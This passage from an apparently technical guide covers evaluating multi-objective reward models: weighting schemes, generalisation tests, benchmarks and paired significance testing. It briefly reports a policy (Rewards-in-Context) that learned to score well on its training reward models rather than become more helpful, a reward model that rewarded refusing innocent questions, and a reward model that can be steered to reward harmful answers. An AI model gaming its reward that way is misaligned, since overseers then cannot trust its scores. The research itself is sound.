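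They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. On safety tasks, the two specialists' activity usually pushed accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. Copying random neurons gave 0.38. On helpfulness tasks, both scores were close to zero. This supports the idea that the two goals compete for the same neurons, at least on safety tasks. However, all the networks were small, and the 2022 experiment found that larger models cope better with mixed data, so the ten-point loss on safety may not carry over to current reward models.

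Policies show a similar trade-off. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes language models trained on preferences about risk, time, social choices and decision-making. Training on 1,000 examples of one type gave the best accuracy on that type but carried over poorly to the others. Training on 1,000 examples of each type gave more balanced results, though it used four times as many examples in total.

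### Ten safety rules, weighted five ways

Helpfulness and harmlessness are unusually difficult to combine. Averaging should work better on dimensions that mostly agree. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten such dimensions in *ENCORE*, the conference version of their work on entropy and safety rules. Each dimension is a rule about a matter such as privacy, toxic language or discrimination. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rated the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on every rule, and the researchers trained a reward model with ten heads to predict the ratings.

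They noticed that rules with more evenly spread ratings agreed less often with human preferences. They measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when every answer gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common:

Hₖ = −Σ_z pₖ(z) log pₖ(z)

Here pₖ(z) is the share of answers that get rating z on rule k. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

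wₖ = exp(−Hₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ / τ)

The default τ is 2, which makes the differences moderate. With natural logarithms, a rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five values has an entropy of 1.61 and gets 45% as much weight as a rule with zero entropy. A very large τ gives equal weights, and a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the rule with the lowest entropy.

The formula needs no preference labels, but a rule's entropy doesn't determine how reliable it is. A rule that rates every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 is always right, yet it has the highest possible entropy for two values. The most weight goes to a rule that gives every answer the same rating, because its entropy is zero, even though it can't rank anything. Li and colleagues prove that fitting weights to preferences leaves a high-entropy rule with almost no weight, but their proof assumes that such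 a rule does not rate better answers higher. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an observation about these ten rules and the model that rated them.

They tested the weightings on the safety part of RewardBench, starting from two networks that other researchers had already trained as reward models:

| Weights on the ten heads | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
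| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| No rules: one head trained on overall preference | 82.7 | 79.3 |

These are the printed averages, some of which do not match the individual task scores. On the first network, equal weights beat a single rule by 9.1 points and the overall-preference model by 2.8. On the second, a closely related network, equal weights did slightly worse than both, and random weights beat all three.

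The single-rule result is an average over three random choices of a rule, so it represents a typical rule rather than the best one. Dawes's proof shows that equal weights beat a typical predictor more easily than the best one. Li and colleagues report how accurately each rule's ratings match human preferences in the training data, but a developer would want to know whether the best of the ten heads, chosen on separate validation data, also loses to equal weights on the benchmark.

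Nearly all the differences between the weightings come from two of the five tasks, because every weighting scores above 90% on the other three. The two are Do Not Answer, which contains requests that a model should refuse, and the half of XSTest containing requests that it should answer. On the second network, going from a single rule to equal weights raised accuracy on Do Not Answer from 68.3% to 84.5% but lowered it on the XSTest half from 56.0% to 42.0%. One would expect this if all ten safety heads lean towards refusal, because averaging removes their separate errors but not the shared one. On the first network, however, equal weights improved both tasks, so a shared preference for refusals can't fully explain the results.

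Differences in scale may explain part of ENCORE's advantage. Ratings with high entropy often have a large standard deviation too, so reducing their weights has some of the same effect as standardising them. The obvious comparison would be equal weights on standardised scores, but Li and colleagues do not describe such a baseline.

All these weightings use the same trained heads, so the experiment does not show which weights to train on.

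### Adding dimensions to overall preference

Developers often have many pairs labelled for overall preference and want to know whether adding ratings on separate dimensions would improve the reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with SMORM, their joint model with a Bradley–Terry head and several rating heads. In one setting, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network on 400,000 preference pairs and UltraFeedback's 240,000 rated answers. In the other, they used 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2's 20,000 rated answers. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

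| Model and head used for scoring | Larger datasets | Smaller datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference only | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Rating heads only, equal weights | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Joint training, overall-preference head | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Joint training, rating heads with equal weights | 63.6 | 65.4 |

Adding the rating heads raised the accuracy of the overall-preference head by 4.6 and 6.8 points in the two settings. Training on ratings alone did worse than training on overall preference alone, and in the larger setting it did no better than chance. Within the joint models, the overall-preference head beat the average of the rating heads by 9.2 points in one setting and 5.6 in the other. Part of this gap may come from weighting the ratings equally. In the HelpSteer2 setting, equal weights reward verbosity, whereas the weights that worked best for the HelpSteer2 researchers penalized it.

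Joint training helped, but the separate dimensions may not be the reason, because the joint model also saw more data. A fair test would average each answer's ratings, use the averages to make additional preference pairs, and train the overall-preference model on those too. If that model also reached 71 or 73, the benefit would come from the extra answers rather than from scoring the dimensions separately.

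Two results suggest that the dimensions explain at most part of the improvement. In the smaller setting, more than half of the improvement came from safety, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%, although safety is not one of HelpSteer2's five dimensions. A competing method, which trains the same network to keep generating good text but uses no ratings, scored 71.5 and 69.5, achieving most of SMORM's improvement over the overall-preference model.

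Data size can matter even when the kind of rating stays the same. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that doubling the multi-attribute training examples, from 284,000 to 569,000, raised a model's average benchmark score from 65.1 to 66.2. The study therefore uses the model trained on the smaller set when comparing ratings with preference pairs, and compares models with 5 and 19 dimensions at a similar data size. SMORM's gains are several times larger than this 1.1-point gain, but its smaller setting starts from far less data, and additional examples usually help more when data is scarce.

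Zhang and colleagues also argue mathematically that joint training should reduce the errors of both kinds of head. Their result assumes that the average of the ratings is positively correlated with overall preference. This assumption is reasonable for dimensions such as helpfulness and correctness, but it would fail for a set of dimensions that mostly rewards refusals when people want answers.

### One conditioned model against specialists

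Conditioning could let one model learn each dimension separately, avoiding the choice between a mixture and a specialist. Jang, Kim and colleagues tested this on image generators in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), using MCDPO, a form of direct preference optimisation.

Each training pair has five labels. One is a person's overall choice, and the other four come from automatic scorers: an aesthetics model, CLIP (which measures how well an image matches its prompt), and two models of overall preference, PickScore and HPSv2. MCDPO gives the generator a list of wins, losses and ties as an input. If image A looks better than image B but matches the prompt less well, the generator learns to prefer A when the input is "win, lose" and B when it is "lose, win". With this input, the labels no longer contradict each other, and the generator can learn from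 them how the dimensions differ.

Conditioning alone did not keep an easy dimension from crowding out a harder one, so the researchers also randomly hid some of the labels during training. Without that step, the win rate for aesthetics rose from 91.8% to 96.0%, but the win rate for CLIP fell from 57.6% to 49.2%.

Jang and colleagues compared the conditioned model with specialist models, each trained on one label. The win rates below come from the automatic scorers. A developer can ask the conditioned model to win on all dimensions or on just one. The last two columns show how often each model's implicit score, calculated from its own probabilities, ranks a pair of images correctly.

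| Dimension | Win rate, specialist | Win rate, conditioned model, all dimensions requested | Win rate, conditioned model, only this one requested | Ranking accuracy, specialist | Ranking accuracy, conditioned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 80.6 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetics | 88.0 | 91.8 | 95.8 | 67.1 | 66.2 |
| HPSv2 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 85.6 | 58.2 | 55.0 |
| CLIP | 49.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
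| Human choice | – | – | – | 57.8 | 58.7 |

When all dimensions were requested, the conditioned model outscored every specialist on the specialist's own dimension. Jang and colleagues attribute this to conflicts that a specialist can't resolve because it can't detect them. But when only one dimension was requested, the conditioned model scored lower than the specialists on PickScore and HPSv2. Both scorers measure overall quality, so they tend to give higher scores to images that are also more attractive and closer to the prompt. Much of the advantage on these two dimensions therefore seems to come from requesting several good qualities at once. The CLIP specialist was also a weak baseline, since it did no better on CLIP than the aesthetics specialist.

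Ranking accuracy is the more relevant measure for reward models, and the conditioned model's advantage in image quality did not carry over to it. The specialists were more accurate on three of the five dimensions and averaged 60.8%, compared with 60.2% for the conditioned model. The practical benefit for scoring was that one network was almost as accurate as five.

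## Testing whether the model generalises

A test supports conclusions only about situations like those held out of training. For a reward model with several dimensions, a developer can hold out preference pairs, weight vectors, prompt sources, whole dimensions, or the scorers that judge the final answers. These tests are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

### What to hold out

The easiest test uses new pairs from the same source. A pass shows that the model learned more than the individual training pairs, but not that it learned the preference itself, because a flaw in the dataset affects training and test pairs alike. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in the published code for LoRe, a method that fits a reward model to individual users. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and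 each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation alone. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% when the researchers gave both answers the same format.

All the answers to a prompt belong in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a model trained on a comparison in which answer A beat answer B may rank A above answer C in the test just because it has memorised A.

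A conditioned model that does well on unseen weight vectors can handle trade-offs it did not train on, provided the new weights change which response is preferred in some pairs. For example, with whole-number ratings from 0 to 4, testing at λ = 0.9 after training at 0.85 tests nothing new, because no pair's preferred response changes between those weights. Holding out the middle of the range is a different test from holding out the ends, since a model that interpolates well may still fail at the ends. If the model is a weighted sum of separate heads, new weights only recombine the same scores, so any failure comes from the heads.

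Testing on prompts from another source shows whether the model depends on the quirks of one dataset. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a shared scoring rule to PRISM, which records the preferences of people from 75 countries, and accuracy on new PRISM pairs rose from 59.0% to 63.3%. On Community Alignment, a similar dataset from five countries, the same rule scored 59.8%, while the original reward model scored 63.6% without any extra training. Fitting the rule to PRISM had therefore lowered accuracy on Community Alignment. A model that passes this kind of test could still depend on a flaw that both datasets share, for example if the same language model labelled them.

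Only a model that reads descriptions or examples can handle a dimension it never trained on. Lee, Cho and Park trained a policy on harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked it to balance humour and helpfulness by changing only the prompt. Its range of trade-offs was four to five times as wide as that of the starting model with the same prompts. This shows that the policy can act on a new request, but only humour was new, since helpfulness was in both pairs. A new dimension may also closely resemble an old one. For example, a model trained on helpfulness would probably do well on correctness because the two ratings are closely correlated.

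The last test uses a reward model that played no part in training to score the answers that a policy wrote or that best-of-n selected. A pass shows that the improvement does not depend on the errors of one particular scorer. People may still disagree that the answers are better, because the second scorer may make the same errors as the first.

### Finding the pairs that flip

Testing unseen weights does not require new labels if the test answers already have ratings on each dimension:

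1. Fix a grid of weight vectors before looking at any results, and keep some of them out of training.
2. Put the ratings on one scale and calculate every pair's weighted margin at each grid point. The sign of the margin gives the correct verdict. Leave out ties, and report separately the pairs whose margins are so small that noise in the ratings could reverse them.
3. Get the model's verdicts at the same grid points. Report its accuracy at each one, including the lowest.
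4. Report accuracy separately on the flip pairs, whose correct verdict changes somewhere on the grid.

This assumes that a person with weights w would judge by the weighted sum. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule in a 500-prompt test built from HelpSteer2. The test specifies a target profile, such as high correctness and low verbosity, and the correct answer is the one whose ratings are closest to it. Five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 complete profiles. A profile can specify medium verbosity, which a linear weight cannot, because it always favours either more verbosity or less. However, plain distance counts a miss on any attribute in the profile equally, whereas weights can make one attribute matter more.

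Pairs whose verdict flips as λ, the weight on helpfulness, changes need a separate figure because most pairs never flip. Suppose a test has ten pairs with ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In seven of them, answer A is better on both, so it wins at every λ. In the other three, A is more helpful but less harmless, and the verdict flips from B to A as λ increases past 1/3, 2/3 and 2/5 respectively.

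Model X always gives the verdict that is correct at λ = 0.5, whatever the weights are. Model Y gives the correct verdict on the three flip pairs at every weighting but always gets two of the other seven pairs wrong.

| λ | Correct verdicts for pairs 8, 9 and 10 | Model X, correct out of 10 | Model Y, correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, B, B | 8 | 8 |
| 0.25 | B, B, B | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | A, B, A | 10 | 8 |
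| 0.75 | A, A, A | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | A, A, A | 9 | 8 |

Model X averages 88% and Model Y averages 80%, and their worst results are the same. Only the results on the flip pairs, 60% for Model X and 100% for Model Y, show that Model Y generalises better.

Even a score of 60% makes Model X look partly responsive to the weights. A stricter test picks one weight vector on each side of a pair's flip point, where the correct preference switches, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. A model that ignores the weights scores zero on this test, while random guessing scores 25%.

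The problem is worse in real data. Helpfulness and correctness favour different answers in only 2.7% of HelpSteer pairs, so a model that ranked perfectly by helpfulness and ignored the weights would score at least 97.3% at every mixture of the two. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about 27 flip pairs, too few for a precise estimate, so the developer should include more of them.

### Hypervolume and the worst-served preference

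Hypervolume can also be calculated from accuracies. Suppose a model gets 90% on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness at one weight vector, and 70% and 80% at another. Measured from (0, 0), each result covers a rectangle, and the two rectangles overlap:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.66

A model that ignores its preference weights and always scores 90% on both objectives has a hypervolume of 0.81. It may well be the better model, but its higher hypervolume is not evidence that the weights steer its behaviour.

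The reference point can also change the ranking. If one method scores (4, 2) and another (2.5, 3), the first leads by 8 to 7.5 when measured from (0, 0), but the second leads by 13.5 to 12 when measured from (−2, 0). Lee, Cho and Park place the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any compared method gets on each dimension. This convention is reasonable, but adding one poor method can then reorder the others.

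A high average can hide poor results for some users. Lee, Cho and Park prove this with a simple construction. Say that 10% of weight vectors are hard to serve, and a change in training lowers the score by 0.2 on those and raises it by 0.2 on the rest. The average rises by 0.16, while the worst-served users lose 0.2. The usual remedy is to report the minimum:

worst-served score = the lowest value, over all w on the grid, of Σₖ wₖ × (average score on dimension k at w)

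They also report the gap between a policy's scores on its best and worst weight vectors, and warn that the gap can be small because the policy doesn't respond to the weights. In their test on harmlessness and helpfulness, the gap was 1.25 for Panacea and 2.00 for Bone Soups, but Panacea also scored lower on its worst weight vector.

For a reward model, the developer can report the lowest accuracy instead of the lowest weighted score. Accuracy is easier to compare across weights because a perfect model would get 100% at every weight vector, whereas even a perfect policy may score lower where objectives conflict.

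### Steering with example comparisons

ICRM, the reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, reads example comparisons before it scores an answer, and the mix of examples takes the place of numerical weights. Its researchers therefore had to measure whether a partial change in the examples produces a partial change in the verdicts. They took examples from a safety dataset and reversed the labels of a share r of them, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On held-out pairs about moral dilemmas, they recorded the share p(r) on which ICRM followed the reversed preference. Then

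calibration error = (1/11) Σᵣ |p(r) − r|

A model that ignores the examples and never follows the reversed preference gets 0.50. One that follows it on half the pairs, regardless of the examples, gets 0.27, and one that always follows the majority of the examples gets 0.18. ICRM got 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64, so it responded to the proportions and not just to the majority. It also did better than a general language model used as a judge.

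The training objective accounted for much of the difference. ICRM's loss includes a penalty that keeps its predicted probabilities from becoming too extreme. On a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, a version trained on the same examples with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss had errors of 0.25 to 0.27, hardly better than always following half. The full version's error fell from 0.24 with four examples to 0.10 with 32.

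This formula needs adjusting for numerical weights, because the share of verdicts that should change depends on the weights at which the pairs flip. In the ten-pair example, A should win none of the three flip pairs at λ = 0.25 and all of them at 0.75. A developer should therefore compare the model's share with the share calculated from the ratings. This check is not enough by itself, since a model can match that share while changing verdicts on the wrong pairs.

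To study the trade-off between answering and refusing, the researchers tested mixtures with shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on two parts of RM-Bench's safety section, one with harmless prompts and one with dangerous prompts. A version based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama network covered a wide range, while one based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen network did well on both parts with some mixtures.

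With 32 examples, the Qwen version reached a hypervolume of 0.99 out of a possible 1, so at least one mixture must have got more than 87% on both parts. The result is excellent, but it is a weak test of steering because the harmless and dangerous requests are different prompts. A model that distinguishes them can get both right without changing its mixture. For helpfulness and safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, the hypervolume was only 0.40, but that could be close to the maximum. If the more helpful response were the less safe one in every test pair, accuracy on one dimension would be 100% minus accuracy on the other, and five mixtures could reach a hypervolume of at most 5/12, or 0.42.

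ICRM's best-known result, a rise from 60.5% to 70.8% on RM-Bench, comes from increasing the number of examples from 1 to 64 and does not involve the mixtures. Most of the rise was in chat, where accuracy went from 48.2% to 70.1%. A fixed Bradley–Terry model got 70.2% overall with no examples, so ICRM mainly caught up with it. However, ICRM was trained on at most 16 examples at a time, and its accuracy still rose from 67.4% with 16 to 70.8% with 64. The fixed model did not benefit from examples, and its accuracy fell to 67.8% with 64.

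The stronger argument for ICRM is that it can adopt a different standard, which a fixed model cannot do. When the researchers reversed all the example labels to favour harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of pairs. Someone could use the same ability to make ICRM reward harmful answers, so the researchers recommend restricting who can supply examples.

### Scoring the same answers with other reward models

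Lee, Cho and Park rescored the answers from their comparison of policy training methods, using a new harmlessness model and a new helpfulness model. MAESTRO, their own method, stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Scores collapsed for Rewards-in-Context, a competing method that trains a policy on examples labelled with their reward scores so that a user can later request particular scores in the prompt. The researchers think the policy learned to score well on the reward models used in training instead of becoming more helpful or harmless.

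Even under the original scorers, though, Rewards-in-Context had the lowest BeaverTails hypervolume of the five methods with reported figures, at 6.60. The new scorers made an already weak result look much weaker.

Changing the scorer also exposed the flaw in the HH-RLHF harmlessness model, which rewarded refusals of innocent questions. Comparing methods under that model alone could not have revealed the problem, because it rewarded all of them for the same refusals. Changing the scorer can therefore be informative even when the ranking of the methods stays the same. Testing on BeaverTails would not reveal this kind of flaw, because refusing its harmful prompts is correct.

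A developer can run this test on a reward model by using it for best-of-n and scoring the selected answers with a different reward model. If the two models disagree, the scores alone do not show which is wrong, but reading a sample of the disputed answers often does, as it did with the refusals.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons of reward models rely on a few public benchmarks. RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 test whether the model's final score is highest for the right answer. MRMBench, which Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing Preference Representations*, tests what information about each dimension the network contains.

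| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy from guessing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 50% | Easy and difficult chat, safety, reasoning |
| RM-Bench | Pick the better of two answers | 50% | Chat, safety, code, mathematics |
| *RewardBench 2* | Mostly, pick the one right answer among four | 25% | Factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus, ties |
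| MRMBench | Predict an answer's rating level on one dimension | Depends on how common each level is | Harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |

The first three do not supply preference weights, so a steerable model has to use some weight vector on them, and the result applies only to that vector. The developer should fix the vector in advance, because choosing the best one afterwards means tuning on the test.

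About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2* are previously unpublished questions from real users, so earlier models are unlikely to have trained on them. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The format explains part of the drop, because a model must rank the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, does this only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

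The "focus" prompts test whether the model rejects answers that miss the question. The "ties" prompts have several right answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, and a model does well if it ranks them all above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The benchmark total also depends on a choice of weights. It is a plain average of the six domains, so each of the 102 ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts.

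The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to prompts from seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, the correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less well in a test of 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring ones produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different family of networks than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts. If a new weighting adds two points on this benchmark, it is therefore more likely to improve best-of-n results than a trained policy.

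MRMBench freezes the reward model and trains a small linear classifier on its internal representation. For each dimension, the classifier learns from about 10,000 to 15,000 rated answers and then predicts the ratings of about 1,000 others. The easy version has two rating levels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three. Huo and colleagues found that no model ranked high on all six dimensions. An 8-billion-parameter model called GPM-LLaMA-3.1 had the best average, with 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one.

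A pass shows that the network contains information about a dimension, so a new linear head could learn to score it. The model's existing score may still not use that information. For example, a network may represent verbosity accurately even if verbosity has no effect on its score.

Some of the accuracies also look suspicious. On the easy version, five of the 16 models in the main comparison got exactly 90.9% for complexity. Two models built on different networks got exactly 74.5% for correctness, the highest result on that dimension. These classifiers probably gave every answer the more common label. If so, a classifier can match the best correctness result without detecting correctness at all. A developer who uses MRMBench should subtract the accuracy of always choosing the most common label from each result.

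Huo and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models, built from two networks with five amounts of training data each. They report that a reward model's MRMBench accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it had a correlation above 0.8 on every dimension. More data probably improved both the representations and the policies, so the correlation may be lower among reward models that differ in other ways, such as their preference weights.

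### Predicting choices and recovering weights

A model can predict a person's choices without finding the weights behind them. Eldagla and colleagues showed this with a method that gives each user a weight vector made of two parts:

w_user = w_shared + d_user

where d_user is the user's personal deviation. (These weights can be negative and need not sum to one.) They first tested it on artificial users with known preferences, all judging the same answers. The personal weights predicted 91% of held-out choices in one test, while a single scoring rule for everyone predicted 52%. But when the researchers checked whose true preferences each fitted user resembled most, in runs that varied how different the users were, about half matched someone else.

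Real data gave a similar result. The researchers divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared scoring rule to each. The two rules had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. But the first half's rule correctly predicted 67.0% of the second half's held-out choices, and the second half's own rule predicted 67.2%, so very different parameters can evidently produce almost the same rankings.

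Even perfect predictions may leave the weights undetermined. Suppose one model has a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head, with weights (1/2, 1/2). Another has a harmlessness head and a head that scores the average of the two qualities, with weights (0, 1). Both give every answer the same score, so no test of their predictions can distinguish them. Training each head on ratings for a named dimension removes this ambiguity. A smaller one remains, because people whose weights lie between the same two neighbouring flip points make all the same choices.

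The personal weights also did not improve predictions for real users. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, weights adapted to five comparisons were 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights, a difference within the variation between runs. When the researchers planted a strong personal preference in the PRISM data, the method found it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found similarly strong preferences in real users, but it may have missed weaker ones.

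Different weight vectors can produce the same ranking of answers. Which one the model has learned still matters if the developer wants to tell users how the model weighs each objective, or apply the fitted weights to another model's heads. In those cases, the developer can generate choices from known weights, fit the model to them, and check how closely the fitted weights match the originals.

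## How much a small difference in accuracy is worth

Half a point of accuracy separates equal weights from a gating network in the ENCORE experiment on ten safety rules, and three points separate equal weights from ENCORE's own weighting. Whether such gaps mean anything depends on how many pairs the test has and how often the two models disagree. A reader can check much of this without access to the models:

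1. Turn every percentage back into a number of pairs, and see whether the subset scores add up to the printed average.
2. Calculate the standard error of each score.
3. Work out how many pairs the two models rank differently, or at least the smallest and largest number that fits the subset scores, and run a paired test.
4. Consider the training run, wrong labels and the number of weightings tried, which the paired test leaves out.
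5. Ask whether a gain of that size would help with the reward model's actual job.

### Turning percentages back into pairs

The safety section of *RewardBench* has 740 pairs in five subsets, and its score is the share of all 740 that a model ranks correctly. Multiplying the percentages that Li and colleagues report by the subset sizes gives these counts of correct pairs for the Llama 3.1 network:

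| Weights or model | Do Not Answer (136) | Dangerous requests (100) | Offensive requests (100) | XSTest, should refuse (154) | XSTest, should answer (250) | Total (740) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-preference model | 110 | 98 | 100 | 154 | 150 | 612 |
| Equal weights | 108 | 98 | 100 | 151 | 176 | 633 |
| Gating network | 105 | 97 | 100 | 151 | 184 | 637 |
| ENCORE | 125 | 98 | 100 | 151 | 181 | 655 |

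Equal weights rank 4 fewer pairs correctly than the gating network and 22 fewer than ENCORE. Do Not Answer accounts for 17 of the 22-pair difference, and the requests that a model should answer account for the other 5.

Recounting also shows that two of the seven printed averages for the Llama 3 network do not match their subset scores. According to the subset scores, equal weights got 568 pairs right, or 76.8%, but the printed average is 77.7%. ENCORE got 646 right, or 87.3%, but its printed average is 83.1%. Either the averages or the subset scores could be wrong. If the subset scores are right, ENCORE leads equal weights by 10.5 points, about twice the printed 5.4. The order of the methods is the same either way.

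Zhang and colleagues make a different kind of mistake in their comparison of large reward models. Their row for the 340B HelpSteer2 model lists 92.0 for easy chat, 95.8 for difficult chat, 87.1 for safety, 91.5 for reasoning and 93.7 for the average, but the four section scores average 91.6. The last four numbers average 92.0, which is the first number in the row and the overall score that the HelpSteer2 researchers published. The row has almost certainly shifted by one column, which would make the difficult chat score 87.1, almost nine points lower than listed.

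Reported scores can be wrong even in a guide to careful evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) lists a fictional model's coding score as 87.7% in one table and 86.7% in the next, and only 86.7% is consistent with the difference shown.

### The standard error of one score

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores would typically vary:

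standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With equal weights, accuracy is 85.5% on 740 pairs, so the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 83.0% to 88.1%.

ENCORE's 88.5% lies just outside that interval, but it has its own standard error of 1.2 points. If the two models had been scored on separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.3² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points. The gap of 3.0 points would then be 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

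This calculation overstates the uncertainty in the difference, because both models ranked the same 740 pairs. A sample with many hard pairs lowers both scores, so part of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

### Only disagreements count

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. Let b be the number of pairs that only model A ranks correctly and c the number that only model B ranks correctly. Then

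z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Pairs that both models rank correctly or both rank incorrectly don't affect z. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and z is above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time. When there are few disagreements, an exact binomial calculation is more accurate than the formula.

The same gap in accuracy is more convincing when the two models disagree on fewer pairs. Suppose A gets ten more pairs right than B. If they disagree on 20 pairs, A is right on 15 and B on 5, and z is 2.2. If they disagree on 40, the split is 25 to 15 and z is 1.6. At 100 disagreements, z is 1.0, which is too small to show that A is better.

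In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use an exact version of the test to check whether compressing a language model has harmed it. One compressed Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points below the original across several benchmarks, and the test gave a probability of about 0.00002 for a drop at least that large by chance. They calculate that in typical comparisons of this kind, treating the two scores as independent would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

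Li and colleagues do not report how often their weightings disagree, but the subset counts set limits. The gating network beats equal weights by 8 pairs in one subset and loses by 3 and 1 in two others, so the two must disagree on at least 12 pairs. They cannot disagree on more than 210, because equal weights get 107 pairs wrong and the gating network 103, and every disagreement is an error by one of them. The same reasoning gives these ranges:

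| Comparison | Lead, in pairs | Possible disagreements | Possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating network over equal weights, Llama 3.1 | 4 | 12 to 210 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| ENCORE over equal weights, Llama 3.1 | 22 | 22 to 192 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| ENCORE over gating network, Llama 3.1 | 18 | 24 to 188 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| Equal weights over overall-preference model, Llama 3.1 | 21 | 31 to 235 | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| Overall-preference model over equal weights, Llama 3 | 19 | 163 to 325 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

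The gating network is more accurate than equal weights, but the z-score for the difference cannot reach 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, no matter how their errors overlap. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

ENCORE's lead over equal weights passes the threshold if the two disagree on no more than 126 pairs, which is probably the case. They would disagree on about 146 pairs if their errors were independent within each subset, but both use the same heads, so they should disagree much less often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses more than 100,000 comparisons of language models to support the rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. By that rule, the standard error here would be 1.3 points and z would be 2.3.

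Most of the gain, though, comes from one subset, Do Not Answer, where equal weights make 28 errors and ENCORE makes 11. The models can disagree on at most 39 pairs there. Even with that many disagreements, the exact test gives a probability of 0.0095, which stays below 0.05 when multiplied by five to correct for examining five subsets. On the other 604 pairs, ENCORE makes five fewer errors, and the probability would be 0.06 even if ENCORE were right in every disagreement. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that ENCORE's weights improve the ranking of refusals on Do Not Answer.

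The evidence on equal weights is mixed in the same way. On the Llama 3.1 network, equal weights beat a randomly chosen single rule by 67 pairs. The z-score is at least 4.0, so the choice of test pairs cannot explain the gap. But the gap might change with a different draw of three rules, and Li and colleagues give no spread for the three they drew.

On the Llama 3 network, equal weights and the overall-preference model behave very differently. Equal weights rank 52 more pairs correctly on Do Not Answer and 90 fewer on the XSTest requests that deserve an answer. These differences nearly cancel in the total, where the lead of 19 pairs is not significant, so a developer choosing between the two models should look at the subsets.

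### Why papers should publish results for each pair

Each of these ranges would be a single value if Li and colleagues had published a 740-row file showing which pairs each weighting ranked correctly. The file would also show which of the mismatched averages are wrong, and it would let others test a subset of the pairs or compare a new weighting with the old ones. *RewardBench* releases the score of every answer for the models it evaluated, so anyone can count the disagreements between those models.

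Where a file is impractical, one extra number is nearly as useful. Miller shows that the paired standard error follows from the two separate ones and the correlation r between the models' results:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

For ENCORE and equal weights, any correlation above about 0.25 would make the three-point gap significant.

A developer comparing two weightings of the same heads can also use fewer labels. The scores alone show which pairs the two weightings rank differently, and only those pairs affect the test. Out of 5,000 unlabelled pairs, perhaps 100 would need a human decision. If people agree with one weighting on 60 of them and with the other on 40, z is 2.0. Kübler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for benchmarks, and found that they could cut the MMLU-Pro knowledge test almost in half and keep most of the questions on which the compressed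 and original models differed.

### How large a test has to be

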